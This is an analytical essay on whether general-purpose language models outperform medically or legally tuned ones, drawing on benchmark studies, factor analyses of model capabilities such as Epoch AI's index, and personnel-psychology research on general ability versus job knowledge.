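*Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (Xue, Quadri and colleagues, 2026) tested these two models and others on photographs of 20 wounds, with 12 questions about each, such as whether the wound was infected and which dressing to use. Gemma 3 answered 81 of the 240 questions correctly. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma got 62 right, and the 27-billion-parameter version got 42. ChatGPT got 174. The researchers took this as a sign that medical tuning alone does not necessarily improve reasoning about wounds.

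The study was small, though, and its marking was harsh. The researchers gave no credit for hedged or ambiguous answers, and they report that MedGemma often hedged, contradicted itself or never gave a direct answer. Seven of the 12 questions had only two or three listed options. A model that guessed at random on those seven and failed the other five would score about 26% on average, so the larger MedGemma, at 17.5%, did worse than guessing. A score that low suggests that the model failed to answer in the required form, and is weak evidence of what it knew. Xue and colleagues also don't state the size of their Gemma 3, so at most one of the two comparisons was between models of equal size. Another medical model, HuluMed, gave 96 correct answers, more than Gemma 3.

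Larger text-only studies of the same pair have mixed results. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested the 4B versions under identical conditions on all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set, and MedGemma scored 6.8 points higher. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) compared the pair on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and on MR-Bench, a new test made from 1,000 real hospital admissions. MedGemma did better on the benchmarks but much worse on MR-Bench, where the model is given a patient's diagnoses and history and must pick the missing drugs, or the right procedures, from eight options.

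| Test | Gemma 3 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions (4B) | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| Average of eight multiple-choice benchmarks (4B) | 44.0% | 51.6% |
| Decisions from hospital records (4B) | 37.1% | 26.9% |
| Wound photographs | 33.8% (size not stated) | 25.8% (4B), 17.5% (27B) |

A plausible reason is that the tuning material looked more like exams than hospital records. *BRIDGE* gives a similar reason for the weakness of medical models, which learned mostly from biomedical literature rather than patient records.

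*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* compared 13 medical models, including MedGemma, with the base models they were tuned from. Twelve scored higher than their bases on the eight benchmarks, and the exception apparently had faulty weights. Ten scored higher on the hospital records. The tuning usually worked, so failed tuning doesn't explain why general models overtake specialist ones.

Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no medical tuning, had the best average on the eight benchmarks, scoring 66.0% against 61.3% for the best medical model. Part of that gap comes from a single test in Chinese, on which the English-centred medical models did badly. Without it, the lead falls from 4.7 points to 1.7. On the hospital records, the lead was only 0.3 points. Most of the medical models were tuned from Llama models that scored about 51% on the benchmarks, so tuning improved the best of them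 a lot, but not enough to match the newer general model.

Tuning a recent model also has mixed results. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tuned eight Qwen models on German medical text, and only two scored higher on a German version of HealthBench than they had before. The same paper cites earlier work on Portuguese law, medicine and accounting in which specialized models beat their general counterparts at every size, with an advantage, measured in computing, that grew with model size. That work measured how well the models predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, the kind of test on which tuning tends to look best.

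### What the general model has already read

Tuning can only add what the base model lacks, and public text covers a great deal of medicine and law. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, the HuatuoGPT-o1 tuning method raised a Llama model's score on hospital records by 31%, but added only 1.5% to the score of a Qwen model that had started much higher. The Qwen model may already have had most of what the method provides, although the Llama model may also have had more room to improve.

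Two other studies fit this explanation. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how a Llama model and its medically tuned descendant, UltraMedical, process medical terms internally. The tuned model did worse on both jargon tests and was overconfident about specialist words. Tuning had mostly amplified components that respond to jargon rather than reorganizing the model's knowledge. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. MedGemma beat Gemma 3 when both worked from memory, but there was no significant difference when both were given the source material.

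German medicine is only an apparent exception. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), tuning on German medical text made a 7B Qwen model about 3.5 times as likely to win against a general model more than three times its size. But that text came from a filtered crawl of the public web, so the small model got more training on pages that anyone training a larger one could also use. Where a profession's documents aren't public, general models lose this advantage.

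General models may also improve at medicine and law by getting better at mathematics or programming. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small general model that reasons at length before it answers, averaged 62.5% on the eight benchmarks, more than any of the 13 medical models, most of which were twice its size. (Without the Chinese test, it falls just behind the best of them.) In *AR-BENCH*, models with extra training in reasoning did best at correcting faulty judgments, the hardest of its tasks. Both results are consistent with skills carrying over in this way, but they don't establish it, because newer models have usually been trained on more text of every kind, including medicine and law.

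### Faults that products add

A specialist product sometimes loses because of what its makers add around the model, and retrieval is an obvious possible cause. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check each stage of a standard retrieval system on 200 questions. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and the models often used the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o's answers were up to 6% less factual with retrieval than without it. Filtering out bad passages and rewriting the search query made retrieval improve results on harder questions, so the problem was poor retrieval, which a company can fix without changing the model.

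Restrictive inputs can do similar damage. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the survey tools of the two big legal research companies on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, when always answering yes would score 50%. An ordinary retrieval system built around a general model had earlier scored 66% or 70%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from each question. That limit can't fully explain the low scores, since Lexis allowed 5,000 characters and still missed most of the laws it should have found.

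The best performer on that test, STARA, was also a specialist system, built by some of the same researchers. It reached 83% by keeping track of how statutes are organized, including their definitions and cross-references. Sutton expected this kind of hand-built knowledge to help in the short term, and here it helped a good deal.

Poor retrieval is a less convincing explanation for the *Nature Medicine* result, because the general models also searched the web, and bad search results can mislead them too.

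### Graders who like good prose

Graders may prefer the general model because it writes better. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the experienced lawyers on the examining committee worried that the models' "deceptive fluency" would fool inexperienced practitioners. The models averaged 72% on factual correctness, but their legal reasoning was right less than 40% of the time.

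Style can also make a specialist model seem more capable than it is. Doll and colleagues tracked their German models through training and had GPT-5-mini compare the models' answers with those of the untuned originals. Preference scores made 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens of medical text, compared with 3.5 billion for scores on factual multiple-choice questions. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving to the end of training. The difference in speed fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that a tuned model can sound like a doctor well before it has comparable medical knowledge.

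When a model grades the answers, the choice of grader can affect the score more than the choice of system. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that the same answers to 500 HealthBench conversations scored 0.247 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 0.420 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But general models also overtook specialist ones on multiple-choice tests, where fluency can't explain the results because nobody grades the prose.

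### How general are the winners?

A model described as general may still have been trained on professional work. AI companies hire doctors, lawyers and bankers to write practice tasks and the criteria for marking them. HealthBench is a public example of such material. OpenAI released it as a test, but a developer could use its criteria and grader for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the grader marks the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned marks. Outsiders rarely learn how much of this material a particular model was trained on.

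A general model that has practised on thousands of tasks written by physicians has had medical training too, so its advantage over a specialist model is weaker evidence that expertise is mostly general. Suppose a doctor who also has degrees in law and accounting diagnoses patients better than a colleague with only a medical degree. That would not show that medicine is mostly general ability, because both doctors went to medical school.

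It also makes the shrinking gains from tuning hard to interpret. If a medical company tunes the newest general model and gains almost nothing, medicine may need little beyond general capability and public text. Or the general model's developer may have already done the medical tuning, so the company is repeating that work. A buyer doesn't need to know which is true, but the two explanations support opposite views of expertise.

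There is some evidence against relying too heavily on this. GPT-4 was doing well on medical exams in 2023, two years before HealthBench came out. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on either, and exams are the part of professional work that public text covers best.

Settling the question would require a developer to train two copies of a general model, one with the tasks that doctors wrote and one without, and test both on clinical work that was in neither copy's training data. If the copy without the tasks did nearly as well, most of the model's clinical performance would be due to general capability and public text, but if it did far worse, much of that performance would be due to the doctors' work.

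## Do a model's scores in medicine, law and finance rise together?

A model's scores in medicine, law and finance mostly rise together, at least on written tests. Across hundreds of models, scores on medical and legal knowledge are very strongly correlated, though researchers have studied finance less. Most analyses also find a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. This factor is weaker evidence for the general-capability view than it seems, because better models also tend to be newer and built with more computing power, and because few of the tests involve a client's files and even fewer involve a client.

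### Finding a general factor in a table of scores

Suppose four invented models each take a test in medicine, law and finance. A simple formula describes every score:

score = difficulty term + loading × general capability + residual

The difficulty term is the test's average score, so it is lower for harder tests. The loading is the number of points a score rises for each extra unit of capability. Each model has a single capability figure for all three tests, and the residual is the difference between its actual score and the score the formula predicts.

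A computer subtracts each test's average from its column, then looks for the capabilities and loadings that give the smallest sum of squared residuals. The table shows the result, with the formula's prediction in brackets after each actual score.

| Model | General capability | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 44 (40) | 24 (30) | 34 (30) |
| B | −1 | 46 (50) | 46 (40) | 31 (35) |
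| C | 1 | 66 (70) | 66 (60) | 41 (45) |
| D | 2 | 84 (80) | 64 (70) | 54 (50) |
| Average score | | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Loading | | 10 | 10 | 5 |

For model D in medicine, the formula predicts a score of 60 + 10 × 2 = 80. The model scored 84, so the residual is +4. In law, the prediction is 70 and the residual is −6. The squared distances of the 12 scores from their test averages add up to 2,522, and the squared residuals add up to 272, so general capability, a single number for each model, accounts for 89% of the variation. A law firm that bought the model with the highest general capability would still get D, although C is better at law.

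This procedure is principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar, but is designed to explain only the variation that the tests share. Either method can also be used to look for a second dimension in the residuals. There is one here, since the models that do better than expected in law do worse than expected in the other two fields.

### How much one factor explains

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to 29 models' results on 27 tasks and concluded that the models' abilities reflect three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of text). But the factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, as one would expect if they shared a more general cause. Twenty-nine models is also a small sample for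 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual statistics.

Larger samples gave a stronger general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found that every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. The average for people taking mental tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models.

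The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component accounted for about half the variation.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 language tasks | Factor analysis | 82% by three factors, 33% by the largest |
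| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and maths | Factor analysis | 66% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | Standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and code | Principal components | Nearly 80% by one, about 97% by three |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components | About 50% by one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 widely used benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% by one |

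These percentages measure different quantities because each depends on which models and tests were included. Epoch AI's tests were unusually varied, with some on video and some on operating a computer. *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflicting results as a sign that researchers have not yet assembled a wide enough range of tests. The percentages also depend on the method of analysis. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors with a technique that keeps them uncorrelated, which tends to divide a general factor among the others.

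### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes the best-known measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The data cover 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, because most models have not been tested on most benchmarks. A common scale is still possible because two models with no benchmark in common can be compared if each shares one with a third model.

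Their formula uses an S-shaped curve, since a score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The published index stretches this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

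The ECI assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". It still predicts scores well, with an average R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit) on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

The index is limited as evidence about the professions, though, because of the benchmarks it uses. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), they fall into five clusters: coding, math, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so a low score for a medical model would not mean it was bad at medicine.

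Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the ECI for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. Each version keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and recalculates a model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a math ECI of 160 does as well in math as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Someone could build a medical version the same way, but it would not show whether medicine was improving more slowly than other fields, because the method rescales every field to rise at the same overall pace.

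### Medicine, law and finance

The most direct evidence on the professions comes from Ilić and Gignac, whose 12 tests included one set of questions on health and another on law and ethics. Scores on the two correlated at 0.98.

All the questions were multiple-choice and came from the same public collection, MMLU. The law and ethics set covered business ethics and philosophy as well as international law. Scores on the health set and the law and ethics set also each had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on a US history test. A model's health score therefore predicted its history score almost as well as it predicted its law score, which suggests the result reflects exams on written knowledge more than anything the professions share. Finance scores may follow the other two less closely, because finance involves more calculation and the health and law sets had lower correlations with the math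 tests, from 0.55 to 0.86.

Even with a correlation of 0.98, the model with the best health score may not have the best law score. The law scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so predicting a model's law score from its health score would typically miss by about 4 points. That error is small compared with the full range of scores, which runs from near-guessing to excellent, but large compared with the gaps between the top models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models score between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, and that as little as 3 points separates the top 15 models on a test.

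The top-ranked models change from one profession to another. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) measured how reliable models' knowledge was in six fields. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the names matter less than the pattern, which matches the one in the invented table. A hospital and a law firm could therefore have good reason to choose different models.

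Legal tasks also don't fit neatly into some of the factor analyses. Burnell and colleagues included two. LegalSupport, which tests legal argument, depended about equally on comprehension and reasoning, but not strongly on either. Questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, were moderately linked to reasoning in one version of the analysis and belonged to no factor in the other. The models of the time may have been guessing at many of these questions. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, medical and legal questions share a factor for specialized knowledge, but a separate factor combines legal reasoning with graduate-level science. If that grouping is right, legal knowledge and legal reasoning are partly different skills, and legal reasoning is as closely related to science as it is to legal knowledge.

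### One ability, or many that grow together?

A general factor could appear in models' scores even if skill in medicine had nothing to do with skill in law, because newer models tend to score higher in both. Similarly, children's shoe sizes predict their reading scores because older children have bigger feet and read better. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks' rankings of models, but cautions that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. One set of results in that comparison runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer of those two higher.

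Computing power has a similar effect. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models built to the same recipe, the general component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training (R² above 0.9). This weakens the general-capability view less than it seems to, because if a developer can improve a model's performance in law and medicine together just by scaling up the same training, the improvement is general in the sense that matters to a buyer, whether or not a single ability underlies it.

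The view that expertise is mostly general capability plus domain knowledge would be harder to defend if developers had to improve models in each field separately. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are independent, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. In the contingent case, the expert-written training tasks that AI companies commission in medicine, law and banking would be one way to do that separate work.

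The variation that the first component doesn't explain gives a little support to the contingent case. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at using computers and other long tasks but poor at vision and advanced math. The five highest scorers were all from Anthropic, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at math. The component was only borderline significant, but the pattern recurs in later data. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude do better at software engineering than their general ECI predicts. The math deficit may be closing, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

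The base models are evidence on the other side, because they showed a strong general component without the later stages of training in which developers usually add expert-written tasks. However, their tests covered things like common sense, school math and short programs. Training on ordinary text improves all of these together, but it may not do the same for a discharge plan or a merger agreement.

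### Skills that the tests leave out

A general factor describes how models differ, so it doesn't capture skills that all of them have or all of them lack. Comparing the invented law firm's two associates similarly revealed little about the importance of the legal knowledge they shared. In that firm's marking scheme, 15 of the 100 marks depended on the client's own files. If a hundred models took that test without the files, they would all get zero for that part, and it would have no effect on a factor analysis of their scores.

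Most benchmarks don't award marks for the institutional part of professional work. In *The AI Productivity Index*, Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 cases from each of four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, corporate lawyer and primary care physician. GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.0%. Because the same models attempt all four jobs, this compares professions better than a set of exam questions does, but the cases still come with the institutional part already done.

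*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the working conditions that the earlier test left out. Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which require a model to work through files and use several applications. The best model completed 24.0% of them on its first attempt. The tasks and the scoring differ from those in the earlier test, so the gap between 67% and 24% doesn't measure the difficulty of handling files. Gemini 3 Flash, Google's cheaper model, came first, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro came fourth. That order could be chance, or it could mean that work with files and tools depends on something that the usual tests don't measure.

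In Epoch AI's analysis too, the tests most like office work are among those that the general factor describes least well. The Agent Company, a benchmark that simulates work inside a software firm, has the largest weight in the second component, and two tests of operating a computer are close behind. None of the three is among the 12 benchmarks that make up most of the general component. Missing data could partly explain this, because Epoch AI estimated many scores from those of similar models, and a test that few models have taken will contribute little to any component. Tests that involve people are scarcer still. The *AI Index Report 2026* describes benchmarks of interaction between people and AI as underdeveloped, because such situations are hard to standardize and score consistently.

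## Does general ability or job knowledge predict how well people do professional work?

General ability and job knowledge both predict performance, and in the most complete recent comparison job knowledge predicts it slightly better. For decades psychologists ranked general ability higher, and some dispute the change. Unlike most AI benchmarks, their studies measure how well people did real jobs, usually by a supervisor's rating. But nearly all the people studied had got through hiring and training, so the results are better evidence of why one worker outperforms another than of what a beginner lacks.

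General mental ability is the capacity to reason, plan, solve problems, grasp complex ideas and learn quickly from experience, according to the definition adopted in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023). Psychologists estimate it by combining a person's scores on several mental tests, much as researchers extract a general factor from AI models' benchmark scores. For example, the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used in hundreds of studies, includes a general ability score that combines tests of vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space.

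Validity is the correlation between a selection measure, such as a test, and later job performance. Suppose an employer picks two workers at random and predicts that the one with the higher test score does the job better. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the prediction would be right 50% of the time at a validity of 0. At the main values in the dispute, it would be right 57% of the time at .22, 60% at .31, 63% at .40 and 67% at .51.

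### How .28 became .51

The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported the figure of .51 for general mental ability in a 1998 summary of 85 years of research. They also reported .48 for job knowledge tests and .54 for work samples, in which an applicant does part of the job. Researchers had cited the summary more than 6,500 times by 2023, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

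The studies behind the .51 had found an average correlation of only .28. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that Hunter raised it in two steps. He first corrected for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, assuming a reliability of .60, which means that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers would correlate at about .60. Dividing .28 by the square root of .60 gives .36.

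The second step corrected for range restriction. An employer who turns away weak applicants ends up with staff whose scores vary less than the applicants' scores did, and the narrower spread hides part of the link between scores and performance, as it did for legal knowledge at the invented law firm. The standard correction is:

corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the standard deviation of scores in the full population divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If r is .25 and U is 1.5, the top of the fraction is 1.5 × .25 = .375 and the bottom is √(1 + 1.25 × .0625), or about 1.038. The corrected correlation is about .36.

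Hunter also used a U of about 1.5. With his .36, the formula gives .50, close to the published .51. The dispute is over what U should be, and nobody in it objects to the formula.

### The revised figures

Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had taken U from the wrong studies. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later check how those hired are doing. If the employer used the test to choose among the applicants, the spread of test scores can be much smaller among those hired. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees, whom the employer almost certainly chose in some other way. About 80% of the studies in this literature are concurrent, but researchers had applied corrections from the predictive ones to all of them.

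A concurrent study can still suffer from range restriction if the employer hired on something else that correlates with the test, such as an interview, but the effect is usually small. Suppose an employer hires the best 30% of applicants on a measure that correlates .50 with ability, which is about as high as such correlations go. The spread of ability among those hired is still .90 of the spread among applicants, a U of 1.11. To get Hunter's 1.5, employers would have had to be extremely selective and hire on something that correlated at least .80 with the ability test. In a later set of 264 studies with the same test, U was just 1.06.

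The team therefore kept the correction for unreliable ratings and mostly dropped the one for range restriction. They admitted that they had used and taught the old corrections themselves.

| Measure | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .19 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .13 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .09 |
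| General mental ability | .51 | .31 | .14 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | .11 |

In a structured interview, the employer prepares the questions in advance, typically from an analysis of the job. Sackett and colleagues point out that the best predictors are now those tailored to a particular job. But job knowledge leads ability by only .09, which is less than either figure varies from one setting to another, so ability could easily be the better predictor in many workplaces.

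Ability tests also add less to a good hiring process than earlier estimates suggested. Dropping the ability test from a set of six common measures cuts their combined validity from .66 to .46 with the old figures, but only from .61 to .56 with the new ones. None of the other five measures was a job knowledge test, so although this calculation shows that an employer can do without ability tests, it doesn't show that job knowledge replaces them.

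The estimate for ability has since dropped again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was .16, or .22 after correcting for unreliable ratings in all the studies and for range restriction in the predictive ones. Sackett and colleagues, who discuss an early version of these results, suggest that the drop may reflect a change in what employers rate. Manufacturing jobs dominated the old data, and employers judged those workers mainly on the quantity and quality of their output. Ratings today may also reward teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on ability. If so, ability may matter as much as ever for the technical part of a job. Comparing the .22 with the .40 for job knowledge also requires some caution, because nobody has redone the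 job knowledge estimate with studies from this century.

### Has the correction gone too far?

In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) think that range restriction affects concurrent studies too, even though these studies have no applicant data with which to measure it. For ability tests, they cite studies in which the spread of scores among employees was around .70 of the full spread, a U of about 1.43. They also cite older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies found similar correlations, which would be odd if range restriction were severe in only one kind, although the two designs also differ in other ways, such as how hard people try on the test. They suggest estimating the spread among applicants for a job by taking the spread in national applicant norms and reducing it by about 10%, since applicants for any one job are a little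 more alike than applicants in general.

The choice of U makes a large difference. The table below applies the formula to Hunter's .36 for jobs of medium complexity, using different values of U.

| U | Where the value comes from | Resulting validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No range restriction | .36 |
| 1.06 | The 264 later studies | .38 |
| 1.14 | A 2014 re-estimate for the same test | .40 |
| 1.43 | Ability tests cited by Oh and colleagues | .48 |
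| 1.50 | Hunter | .50 |

The formula that gives .50 assumes that employers selected on the test itself. Schmidt and others later developed a formula for indirect selection, which gave .62 for the same medium-complexity jobs, according to *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019). One set of studies has therefore yielded values from .36 to .62, depending on an assumption about people the researchers never tested.

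Kulikowski argues that employers select for ability even without an ability test, because they look at education and hold interviews, and that people also drift towards jobs that suit their ability. He also complains that the revision neglected job complexity. Ability predicts performance better in complex jobs, and Schmidt and Hunter's .51 is for jobs of medium complexity, while the .31 covers jobs of every kind.

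He is right that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but job complexity explains little of the gap. In the older Employment Service studies, the correlation was .28 for medium-complexity jobs and .25 for all jobs, or .36 and .32 after correcting for unreliable ratings. So complexity accounts for about .04 of the fall from .51 to .31, and range restriction for about .15. Sackett and colleagues included every kind of job because the estimates for interviews and other measures do too.

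In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, a reply to a critique, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) gave their reasons for thinking that severe range restriction is uncommon in concurrent studies, which use current employees. They also stressed that they favour correcting for restriction whenever a researcher has the necessary information. Concurrent studies rarely report how the employer chose the employees.

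The two sides are partly answering different questions. An employer choosing among qualified applicants wants to know how well the test works on those applicants, who already resemble each other because of the sorting Kulikowski describes. A small correction seems right for that purpose, and the later studies' U of 1.06 is the best evidence for one. Someone asking how much ability matters for becoming a good lawyer at all has to consider the people who never got into law school. A larger correction then makes sense, but only as a rough guess, because nobody has observed those people practising law.

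### Professional jobs

The averages cover all kinds of work, so they may describe professional work poorly. Sackett and colleagues deliberately left out analyses limited to a single family of jobs. The closest estimates for the professions come from Hunter, who put the validity of ability at .56 for the most complex jobs, .50 for those in the middle and .39 for the simplest. Salgado and Moscoso reanalysed 467 reports on the same test and also found that validity depended on complexity, though their estimates were slightly smaller. Ability therefore probably predicts performance better for lawyers than the overall average suggests, but how much better is uncertain because all three of Hunter's figures include his large correction for range restriction.

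Supervisors also agree less about how well people do complex jobs, where the reliability of their ratings is about .48, compared with .60 in simple jobs. Using .48 instead of .60 would raise every estimate by about 12%, for both job knowledge and ability, so it wouldn't change which one predicts performance better.

Ability tests may also have been too narrow. In the 1990s, many psychologists concluded that predicting performance required "not much more than g", their symbol for general mental ability. Once they knew a worker's general score, separate scores for verbal or numerical ability added almost nothing. In *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Nye, Ma and Wee (2022) suspected that this result came from the choice of tests, because verbal and numerical scores correlate so strongly with the general score that they can add little to it. When the researchers pooled studies of a wider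 range of abilities, those least correlated with general ability substantially improved predictions of performance in training and on the core tasks of a job.

In one earlier study of a single occupation, tests of abilities such as visual processing, auditory processing and speed explained a further 8% to 10% of the variation in Navy pilots' training performance. Such abilities may also matter for surgeons and radiologists, but that seems less likely for tax lawyers. The finding complicates the general-capability view because these abilities are neither general capability nor knowledge that someone could look up.

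### Does ability work through knowledge?

In Hunter's causal model, as Kulikowski summarizes it, people with higher ability do their jobs better because they acquire more job knowledge, and acquire it faster. Under this model, an able trainee accountant has an advantage mainly because she has learned more accounting by the end of the year.

Hunter estimated that ability predicts success in training with a validity of .54, compared with .45 for performance on the job. Sackett and colleagues still consider ability the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, although nobody has yet rechecked whether the training figures were corrected too much.

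A path analysis can estimate how much of ability's effect on performance passes through job knowledge. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between ability and knowledge at .48. In the revised table, the correlation with performance is .40 for knowledge and .31 for ability. Among workers of equal ability, the effect of knowledge is then (.40 − .48 × .31) ÷ (1 − .48²), or .33. Multiplying that by .48 shows that .16 of ability's .31 effect passes through knowledge and the other .15 does not.

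| Figures used | Validity of ability | Through job knowledge | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 figures for both | .51 | .15 | .36 |
| Revised figures for both | .31 | .16 | .15 |
| This century's figure for ability, revised figure for knowledge | .22 | .18 | .04 |

On the 1998 figures, most of ability's effect bypassed job knowledge, the opposite of what Hunter's model claims. The lower estimates fit the model much better, although the people who quote them are usually critics of ability testing. But this is a rough calculation that combines averages from different studies and decades, and the last row mixes a new figure with an old one. Hunter had better data for this, from about a dozen studies that scored people on samples of their work. Most of these studies also tested job knowledge, and he found that it explained much of ability's predictive power.

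The "other routes" are also hard to interpret. They could include solving problems that no training covered, which would reflect general capability, or using practical know-how that able people pick up quickly and that a written test of job knowledge misses.

Years of experience predict performance poorly, with a validity of .07. This counts against the view that professionals gain most of their skill simply by doing the job for a long time, though psychologists who study expertise distinguish practice from time spent in a job.

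### What carries over to AI

These correlations don't show what expertise consists of. Legal knowledge, for example, could be nearly everything a beginner lacks and still explain only a small part of the differences among practising lawyers. The range restriction formula illustrates this. Suppose that knowledge of the law varies five times as much among all adults as among practising lawyers. A validity of .40 for legal knowledge would then become 2.0 ÷ √(1 + 24 × .16), or .91. This figure is only an illustration and not a credible estimate, because the formula assumes that the linear relationship among lawyers also holds for people who have never studied law.

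Ability accounts for about 10% of the variation in rated performance (a validity of .31), and job knowledge accounts for 16% (.40). Some of the rest comes from effort, cooperation and dependability, which supervisors value but few people would call expertise, so the variation that ability leaves unexplained can't all be credited to specialized expertise. In a large US Army project in the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each step. Nearly everyone tries hard under those conditions, and Sackett and colleagues expect ability to predict such performance better than it predicts ordinary work over a year. An AI benchmark is much more like the radio test than like a year of ordinary work, so the low correlations with supervisors' ratings probably understate how much general capability would help a model on a well-defined task.

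Ability matters to people in training partly because they have a lot to learn in little time. A language model has been trained on much of a profession's public literature before its first task. If job knowledge is what produces good work, as in Hunter's model, the language model should work about as well as people who get similar scores on tests of job knowledge. Greater general capability would then help mainly with problems that the literature doesn't cover.

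Tests of job knowledge may predict performance partly because people usually gain knowledge and practical experience together. A lawyer who scores well on non-compete law, for example, has probably handled some disputes about it. A model can have the knowledge without that experience. If its work is much worse than its test scores imply, experience probably contributes something that the test doesn't measure. The results of models that sat the Polish appeal chamber's exam looked a little like this, with much better scores on facts than on legal reasoning. But those models were from 2025 or earlier, and weak reasoning would produce the same pattern whether or not experience matters.

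## What does the psychology of expertise predict for a system trained on text?

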